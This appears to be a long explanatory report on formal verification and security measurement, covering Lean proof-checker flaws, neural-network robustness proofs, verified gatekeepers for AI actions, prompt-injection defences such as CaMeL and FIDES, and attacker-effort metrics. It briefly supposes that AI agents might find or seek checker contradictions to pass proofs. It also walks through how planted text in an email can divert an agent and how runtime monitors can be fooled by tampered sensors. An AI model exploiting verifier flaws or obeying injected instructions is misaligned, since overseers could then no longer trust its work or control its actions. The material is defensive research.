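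A different kind of flaw lets someone prove a false statement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an example from September 2026, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that returns part of a text. If the requested position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the result was empty, and ran the compiled version to prove that it was not. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

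The trick needs an option called native_decide, which tells Lean to accept the results of compiled code. It does not exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks each step of a proof. Using native_decide adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists this as an extra assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the contradiction within five days.

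An honest mathematician is unlikely to make this mistake. But AI agents try huge numbers of steps and keep whatever the checker accepts, so they could stumble on such a contradiction or look for one. People who check AI-written proofs now take precautions against this. When Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the organisations behind Lean converted it to a plain data format, in case the original files contained malicious code, and then ran it through several separately written proof checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in the others, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written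 programs do not fail independently.

Many programs also depend on checkers that nobody has fully verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a December 2026 study in which Claude looked for the rules a program should obey and tried to argue informally that the code obeys them. When the argument failed, the code often had a bug. This method found several dozen flaws in the Rust compiler's safety checks and more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program is safe to run inside the Linux kernel. One of the Rust flaws let the compiler accept supposedly safe code that used memory after releasing it.

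How much such a flaw matters depends on who can reach it. Anyone who can send a file to a Lean program could have used the runtime bug. An attacker must supply a proof to use the contradiction in Lean, and source code to use the Rust flaw. The eBPF verifier is more exposed, because it checks programs that may come from an attacker. The Rust flaws also matter for proofs like the ones about SymCrypt, because the tool that translates Rust into Lean relies on Rust's rules about memory. A malicious contributor might write code that gets around those rules, though Microsoft's own programmers are unlikely to.

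### Who checks the specification?

A proof gives attackers less to search, because they can ignore the verified code and concentrate on its boundary, meaning the specification, the environment model and the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in parts of verified systems that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. For Signal, Libnanews puts the specifications and machine descriptions that people must trust at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proof. Neither figure includes the processor or the operating system, which are much larger than the programs running on them.

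Developers can help by publishing what their proofs depend on. The Ethereum Foundation does this for its proofs about SP1, a program that produces evidence that another program ran correctly. Its list includes the official description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate that description and SP1's code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves.

Theorem statements are easier to check in mathematics than in software. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program compared the theorem at the end of its proof with the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and confirmed that they match. Mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, and it fits on one line. No library contains an agreed statement of what a messaging app or a hospital database should do.

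AlphaProof Code's developers spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Kleppmann expected this problem but thought it manageable, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. But Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes prove specifications that nobody would want, and it calls checking specifications against people's intentions perhaps the most important open problem. Both views can be right, because even if a short specification is quick to read, the reader has to notice what is missing from it as well as what is wrong.

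Agents can write specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on a benchmark of programming problems. They judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's check, which compares a specification with a reference version. Some of the difference probably comes from specifications that are reasonable but not equivalent to the reference. Real projects usually have no reference, so people have to judge for themselves whether a specification is valid.

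Anthropic's December study also suggests that stating the right property is harder than checking it. In one experiment, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs using informal correctness proofs. It found eight when given only the source code, and all 21 when also given the rule each program should obey. Newer models could recall about half of these bugs from training, which may have raised both scores but is unlikely to explain the gap. An attacker with a good model can also look for unstated rules and may find one that the specification omits.

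Developers can test a specification by checking whether it rules out known bugs. DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and AlphaProof Code proved that both versions were insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is not empty, although this method tests only for mistakes people already know about. Developers can also prove that a specification implies simpler statements that users can judge, such as "nobody can read a message without one of these keys".

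The running code also has to match what people proved. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code. The developers do not promise that the three agree. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only what the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but those tests don't prove that they always will. Someone also still has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

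Testing is more effective at the boundary than across a whole system, because there is much less code to cover. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the interface code, the specifications and the verification tools, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of new bugs.

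## Can an AI model or agent be proved safe against attack?

A neural network is a long series of calculations that use millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted automatically during training. Developers often have examples of what the network should do but no precise specification, as with Goodloe's bird pictures. Researchers have instead tried to prove properties of the network as a whole, of the effects its outputs would have on the world, or of the ordinary software that acts on those outputs. For language-model agents, proofs about the surrounding software are currently the most useful.

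### Local robustness

An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius r, if this is impossible within a distance r:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r.

Here f(x) is the label and ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs. In the earlier notation, P means that the label stays the same, and E means that the attacker can move the input by at most r. Some proofs measure distance by the largest change to any one value, and others use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

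There are too many altered images to test them all. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and if each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits. Most verification tools instead use bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take.

Take a toy network with two inputs, a and b, which are both 0.5 in the original image. The attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network calculates

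h₁ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, a − b)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

and labels the image a stop sign if y is above zero. Working forward one line at a time, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest value of y then appears to be 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, which would change the label. But those values never occur together, because h₁ is 0.3 only when both inputs are 0.4, and then h₂ is zero.

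A better tool keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on a and b, and splits the problem where the second "max" switches:

- If a ≤ b, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁, which is at least 0.3.
- If a > b, then y = (a + b − 0.5) − 2(a − b) = 3b − a − 0.5, which is at least 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

In both cases y stays above zero, so no change within the limit can remove the stop sign label. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 switches that the tool cannot settle in advance could need about 10¹⁵ cases.

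### What verification tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property of a neural network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The networks varied widely in size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

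| Benchmark | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | The label is the same throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys set rules across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
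| Indoor robot cameras (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves about 0.01 mm or turns about 0.00025° |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change within set limits |

The winner's total score implies that it settled at least some problems in all 24 benchmarks of the main track, including the one whose network has 138 million parameters. But the properties are very modest. A change of 1/255 is the smallest step in brightness that a standard image file can store, and a robot's camera moves more than 0.01 mm whenever the robot moves.

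Accuracy falls as the radius grows. One benchmark uses classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small photographs, one of these classifiers labels 84% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66% are both correctly labeled and robust to changes of 2/255. For a classifier trained to resist changes of 8/255, the figures drop to 57% and 35%.

Building such tools has become much easier. Two researchers created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second in the competition and settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. Eight other tools each gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program could check, so anyone relying on a "proved" verdict has to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues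 name such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its standard form in 2019, works without analysing the inside of the network. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and outputs the most common label. A small change by the attacker barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it has little effect on how often the network outputs each label.

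Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The network gives a noisy copy the leading label with probability at least p₁, and gives any other label with probability at most p₂. The result of the vote then cannot change within a straight-line distance of

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. With noise of σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so r = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

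The formula assumes the worst network that fits those probabilities. Moving the input a distance d shifts the noise by d/σ standard deviations. The leading label loses the most when the boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's path. Its probability then falls to Φ(2.33 − d/σ). At d = 1.16, this is Φ(0) = 0.5, and the other label has risen to 0.5. At any shorter distance, the leading label is still ahead.

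The defender has to estimate p₁ by sampling. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99. Random testing works here, even though an attacker chose the image, because the defender draws the noise and the attacker cannot predict it. An attacker who can submit many images may eventually get a sample that overstates p₁, so the defender needs a higher confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, the same bound requires about 690 copies that all receive the same label.

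If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers an attack that changes every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by about five brightness steps out of 255. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a distance of √3, or 1.73. More samples would increase the radius only slightly, to 1.86 at 95% confidence even if 30,000 copies all had the same label. More noise would increase it further, but would also make the images harder to classify.

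### Why a small distance does not describe a prompt

These distances suit an attacker who wants a changed image to look the same to people. They fit other attacks poorly, even on cameras, because someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised for the US National Science Foundation, criticises much robustness work for using "narrow and artificial threat models". It notes that real disturbances to vision systems include rain, fog and changes to the scene.

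An attacker who writes to a language model has no reason to stay close to any original text. In prompt injection, the attacker can write an entire email or web page of any length and on any subject.

Distance between texts is also a poor guide to how the output should change. "Pay the invoice" and "Do not pay the invoice" are nearly identical, but an agent should treat them differently. The first sentence and its French translation share almost no words, but should lead to the same action. A model proved never to change its output after a small edit would therefore handle some inputs wrongly, and the proof would not cover most of the texts an attacker could write.

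The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to verify that a classifier handles different wordings of the same meaning. In one of its datasets, the task is to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated misspelled and reworded versions of each sentence, and a language model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all of these lists, and verification tools attempt to prove that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. The proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box, so an attacker can look for one. It also doesn't cover the language model, which is far larger than the classifier.

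Faster tools would not be enough to fix this. Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as the largest network in the competition, but even a tool that could handle it would need a specification. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. "The reply does not help anyone make a weapon" is an example. Developers can train a second model to judge replies, but a proof about that judge's verdicts would not show whether the verdicts are right.

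### Checking outputs against a model of the world

Instead of specifying every safe reply, engineers could specify which consequences are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- The world model describes what could happen as a result of each output from the AI.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
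- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, an output or a controller satisfies the specification.

An AI's proposed action takes effect only if it passes this check. The check does not depend on the AI being trustworthy, so even an attacker with complete control of the AI cannot make it carry out an action that fails the check.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers several objections, the most important from Andrew Dickson. His *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use, and human behaviour is even harder to model. The verifier would also need detailed data about the current state of the world.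 Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its software but not about the landing.

Defenders of formal verification agree that no model is complete, but argue that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, an AI might control the heater on a chemical tank that must stay below 50°C. The model gives only a range for the heating rate, from one to three degrees a minute. At 40°C, the verifier approves three minutes of heating, which would bring the tank to 49°C at most, and refuses four, which could bring it to 52°C. If the true rate is two degrees a minute, four minutes would have been safe, but refusing them only reduces production somewhat.

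A model of this kind can also leave the attacker's choices unspecified. The verifier then checks the worst case, as in the robust optimisation described earlier, so nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. Where analysts have sound probabilities for other events, the result can be a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C" rather than a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

Two further measures protect against errors in the model. The first is a runtime monitor that checks what happens against the model. If the tank warms faster than the model allows, say by five degrees in a minute, the monitor hands control to a simple backup that turns off the heater. The second is to have the verifier prove only that the backup could still make the system safe after the next step or two, which is easier than proving the AI's whole plan safe.

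Such monitors are better at catching accidental modelling errors than deliberate deception. Suppose an attacker makes the thermometer read 40°C when the tank is at 48°C. The verifier approves three minutes of heating, which could take the tank to 57°C, and the attacker can send the monitor false readings that rise by a believable two degrees a minute. Engineers could include sensor tampering in the model, but if every reading might be false, the verifier could never approve any heating. They would need a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach, and the assumption that it is out of reach would become part of E.

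How far the approach extends depends on how much of the world the model must include. The defence's example is a robot that learned table tennis in a simulation, which approximates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but as acknowledged in the defence, the approximation has no certified error bound.

Proofs about simple control systems are more solid. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. A small network marks some states as safe, and the tools must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together, these proofs show that a system starting in a marked state stays safe for as long as the model of the system is accurate, which answers Dickson's objection that guarantees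 would cover only short periods. But this approach depends on having a simple model. For a general assistant that writes code and sends email, the world model would have to include the people who read the emails and every computer the code might affect.

### What Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has delivered

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. This would then persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI to act only through a gatekeeper that verifies its actions.

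ARIA has since changed much of this plan. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million for that work into software tools and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

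By late 2026 the programme had produced more theory than working systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists university and independent teams working on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and some of these projects have closed. The intended result is a single definition of those languages, about as long as a dissertation. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is still building and testing the verification toolkit. The page's main applied example is a project on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the supply chains work and is now developing tools with companies.

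ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build verified cybersecurity products. These will face a harder test than the earlier work, because a red team using AI tools will try to break them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Dalrymple suggested that the first demonstration be a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. This is a sensible choice because a firewall handles data in known formats and its environment is much easier to model than a power grid. But it would do little to test the original claim that advanced AI can control complex physical systems with a proof of safety.

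### Separating instructions from data

A language-model agent reads emails and web pages that anyone may have written, and it can also send messages or move money. Prompt injection exploits this combination by planting instructions in the text the agent reads. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich assume that such instructions will sometimes take control of a model. Their system, CaMeL, limits what the agent can do when that happens.

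Suppose a user writes, "Send Friday's agenda to the address in Priya's last message." CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts an address, fetches the agenda and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program has to make sense of the message, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model cannot use any tools and can return only the kind of value the program asked for, in this case an email address.
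4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to see it. Before every action, it checks these labels against a security policy.

Now suppose that Priya's message includes an attacker's text telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a certain address. The privileged model never reads the message, so the text can't add a step to the program. But it might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Priya's. A policy could allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have access to it, or to addresses the user typed. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

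In a proof about this design, S is the interpreter, P is "every action obeys the policy", and E allows both models to output anything. The proof does not depend on any property of a neural network. It does not weaken as attackers get better at writing prompts, because E already includes the worst output a prompt could cause. The trusted base still contains the interpreter, the labels and the agent's tools, and a bug in any of them could let an attacker through.

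### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, workplace chat, banking and travel booking. It has 97 tasks for an agent to complete and 629 test cases in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without it. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

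The design itself makes some of the lost tasks impossible. If a user says "do whatever the email asks", the privileged model cannot write a plan without reading the email, and letting it read the email would restore the original weakness.

CaMeL controls actions, so it does little to stop false information. If a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews, a planted review can make the quarantined model write that the product is excellent, and the summary reaches the user without breaking any policy. If the user pastes the attacker's text into the request itself, the privileged model treats that text as trusted, and the attacker could choose any action that the policy allows.

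Information can also leak through what the program does. Suppose a program visits a web page once for each unpaid bill in a private file. The owner of the page can count the visits and learn the number of bills, although the program never sends that number. CaMeL has a stricter mode that treats everything inside such a loop as depending on the private file, so the policy can block the visits. But this mode also blocks harmless programs more often.

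Someone also has to write the policies. Loose policies permit harmful actions, while overly strict ones make the agent keep asking the user for approval. A user who sees dozens of these requests a day may start approving them without reading them, and one such approval is enough for an attack to succeed.

### Later designs

Later systems are designed to recover some of the lost flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, which also labels data and checks the labels before each action, but whose planner can choose the next step after seeing earlier results. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner. When the planner needs information about that text, a separate model can provide it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but cannot fit a new instruction into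 a yes or no.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. The strictest lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This suits a customer service agent that looks up orders or resets passwords, but it would be useless for research on the web. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

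Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have a trusted model write the full plan in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear, so planted text cannot add a step. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, a much greater loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. The researchers also found a new attack, in which a misleading button or window steers the agent into the wrong branch. The guarantee still holds in this case, because the trusted model wrote every step the agent takes, but the attacker has influenced the outcome.

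### Proving which model replied

All these designs assume that the agent is running the model its developer chose. A customer who sends a request to an AI company cannot normally check this. The company might substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder might alter the reply on its way out. Outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public receives.

FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic and its partners, addresses this with a cryptographic proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's parameters without listing them. It then sends a proof with each reply, and the customer checks that the committed model produced it. Help Net Security gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick:

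| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one high-end graphics processor |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

Per graphics processor, this takes about 72 times the computing resources of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the developers tested. A provider is therefore more likely to prove a random sample of replies than all of them. The provider would have to be unable to predict the sample when it answered. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for the replies it expected to prove.

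FlashProve can prove that the committed model wrote a given reply, but not that the reply is safe. If planted text causes the model to reveal a password, the proof for that reply can still be valid. The proof can help with security by showing that a reply came from the same model an evaluator tested, so the evaluator's findings apply to the model people actually use.

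## Can security be stated as the attacker a system withstands?

An evaluator's findings about a system are hard to use unless they state what kind of attacker it can resist. Engineers who protect reactors, aircraft and bank cards have the same problem. Estimating a yearly probability of attack would mislead them because attackers respond to the defence, so they describe an attacker and require the system to withstand it. They then don't need to estimate how likely an attack is, and they can test how likely the described attacker is to succeed.

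### The design basis threat

US nuclear plants must be able to defeat a specified adversary, the design basis threat, with their barriers, guards and response plans. A federal regulation outlines this adversary as a group of well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from someone who works at the plant. They have automatic weapons and explosives, and they can use vehicle bombs or attack the plant's computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not publish further details, which a real attacker could use to decide how large a force to bring.

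The NRC bases the description on the tactics of real terrorist groups and considers changing it as the threat changes. The agency regularly consults intelligence and law enforcement authorities, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a page from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In a 2005 law, Congress also listed criteria for the NRC to consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2010). In its 2007 revision, the NRC assumed for the first time that attackers could work in several teams and enter at several points.

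The choice of attacker also depends on what a regulator can reasonably ask of a private company. The 2007 revision left out an attack with an airliner, because the NRC considered defending against one a job for the military and aviation security. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. This gave the impression that the threat reflected what companies thought they could afford to defend against. A plant can therefore meet the requirement and still be unprepared for an attack that experts consider possible.

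The NRC has regularly tested plants with mock attacks since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Since the 2005 law, each plant has had to undergo one at least every three years. A trained team tries to reach the plant's vital area and simulate the destruction of a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss could lead to a release of radiation. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* adds that members of the US Special Operations Forces help plan the scenarios, advise the mock attackers and evaluate both sides.

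Fault trees can help guards decide what to protect, even without the probabilities of accidental failure. In the earlier example of two cooling channels that share a water tank, the target sets are the pair of channels and the tank alone. An attacker would probably choose the tank, however reliable it is, because it is only one target.

Mock attacks happen too rarely to show that a plant's probability of failure is low. With one exercise every three years, a plant needs 30 years to win ten in a row. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, ten straight wins would give 95% confidence only that the mock attackers would win less than 26% of the time, and that calculation assumes a 30-year-old exercise is evidence about today's guards. A lost exercise is more useful because it reveals a weakness the plant can fix. The NRC describes finding such deficiencies as the purpose of the exercises.

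### Grading attacks on aircraft and security products

RTCA, the body behind DO-178C, publishes separate standards that aircraft designers use for attacks on electronics. DO-326A sets out a process for showing that an aircraft is secure, and DO-356A gives methods for carrying it out. Both cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data but not bombs or radio jamming.

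Security engineers take the failure conditions from the safety assessment and ask which of them an attacker could cause. Suppose false altitude readings would be catastrophic, and a mechanic's laptop can load new software into the computers that calculate altitude. The engineers trace the route from the laptop to those computers, list the protections along it and judge how hard they would be to get past. The more severe the outcome, the stronger the protection must be. Engineers use the same severity grades in both assessments, but for security they grade the difficulty of an attack instead of calculating its probability, so there is no equivalent of the 10⁻⁹ ceiling.

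The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, turn this kind of judgement into a score. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and give each attack points for what it would require. These are the main scores in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
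| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made types |

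The total gives the "attack potential" needed to carry out the attack: basic (below 10), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) or beyond high (25 or more). A product resists attackers of a given grade if every attack the evaluators find requires a higher grade.

Suppose the easiest attack on a card reader requires an expert (6 points), a month of work (4), restricted design documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18, which rates as moderate, so the card reader resists attackers up to the enhanced-basic grade. A few years later, an AI tool lets a proficient person (3) do the same work in a day (0). The total drops to 11, and the same card reader now resists only basic attackers.

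To assign the scores, evaluators must state their assumptions, which a second laboratory can dispute one at a time. But the points are conventions. Three months of work count the same as difficult access to the product, and nobody has shown that they stop attackers equally well. The total also covers only attacks the evaluators thought of.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort instead of operating time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so operating time is a poor measure of its security. An assessor would instead estimate the probability that a system survives an attack of a given effort, or the mean effort to the next breach in place of the mean time to failure. Security would be easier to compare with reliability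 if engineers could measure effort directly.

Effort here includes money, skill and equipment as well as the attacker's time. It also covers work the owner never sees, such as practising on another copy of the system, and attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe. Estimating breaches per year would also require a model of how much effort attackers will spend each year. Littlewood and colleagues left that model out, partly because the information is hard to obtain and partly because they regarded the ability to resist a given effort as a property of the system itself.

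They also criticised the security grades of their time, such as those in the US government's "Orange Book", which recorded the safeguards a developer had built in. A higher grade did not guarantee that a system would resist attacks better. The process evidence for aircraft software has the same weakness.

To find out whether anyone could collect data on effort, a group that included Littlewood let students attack a working computer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, describe the pilot experiment:

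- The target was a set of 22 Unix workstations with a shared file server, which other people continued to use as normal.
- The organisers wanted 10 to 15 attackers. They chose final-year students who worked with computers in their spare time, and gave them ordinary user accounts.
- The attackers could touch the workstations but not the file server. The organisers did not plant any flaws.
- The students reported what they did, while an experimenter monitored them and the system's usual administrator carried on as normal.

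The pilot was meant more to test the method than to produce a security figure. Jonsson and Olovsson analysed data from the intrusion experiments in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997). They suggested that attackers first learn about a system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. They expected most breaches to come in the middle phase. The times between breaches in that phase fitted an exponential distribution, which reliability engineers often assume for random failures.

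This is encouraging for systems that face ordinary attackers with known methods, but much less useful for a system that must withstand experts, because experts are the most likely to succeed in the third phase. Such a system would also produce little data. If breaches follow an exponential distribution, a version of the 3/n rule applies: T hours of unsuccessful attacks support 95% confidence that the mean effort to a breach is at least T/3. Fifteen students who each worked for 40 hours without a breach would support a mean of at least 200 hours. Supporting a mean of at least 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person, and the result would apply only to attackers of similar ability. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that have modest security requirements, because only these would suffer enough breaches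 to study.

### Calculating effort from known weaknesses

Another approach is to calculate the effort from a map of a system's weaknesses. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, drew a graph whose points are sets of privileges, such as control of one user's account. An arrow from one point to another is a way to get from the first set of privileges to the second, such as guessing a password. Each arrow has a success rate λ. The probability that the attacker succeeds with effort x or less is 1 − exp(−λx), so the mean effort is 1/λ.

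Suppose an attacker must take over a colleague's account and then an administrator's, and each step takes ten hours on average. The mean effort is 20 hours. Now suppose a second route appears through another colleague. Its first step also takes ten hours on average, but its second takes 100. The new mean depends on how the attacker behaves:

- An attacker who pursues every available step, including those on the other route, needs about 18 hours.
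- An attacker who commits to whichever colleague's account they enter first needs 60 hours.

In the second case, adding a weakness makes the system look three times as secure. The arithmetic is correct for an attacker who follows that rule, but a real attacker stuck on the harder route would probably go back and try the other one. Effort-based measures therefore still depend on a model of the attacker's choices.

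Ortalo and colleagues used their tools to monitor a large working system for more than a year and checked whether changes in the measure made sense given the events that caused them. They did not expect to compare the measure with successful attacks, because real attacks were too rare. They wanted to track whether one system was becoming more or less secure, which they considered more important than comparing systems.

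Many security measures have not been validated. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed 90 papers published between 1981 and 2008 that tried to quantify security, and found little evidence that their measures predict how secure systems are in use. Few of the papers compared their methods with real data, and many borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability engineering without showing that they hold under attack. Large records of exploited vulnerabilities have become available since the survey, but they mostly count successful attacks and rarely record how much effort attackers spent.

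### Work factors in cryptography

Cryptographers have the best numeric measure of an attacker's effort, the work factor, which is the amount of computation that the best known attack needs. If a secret key has 128 random bits and the only known attack is to try every key, the work factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

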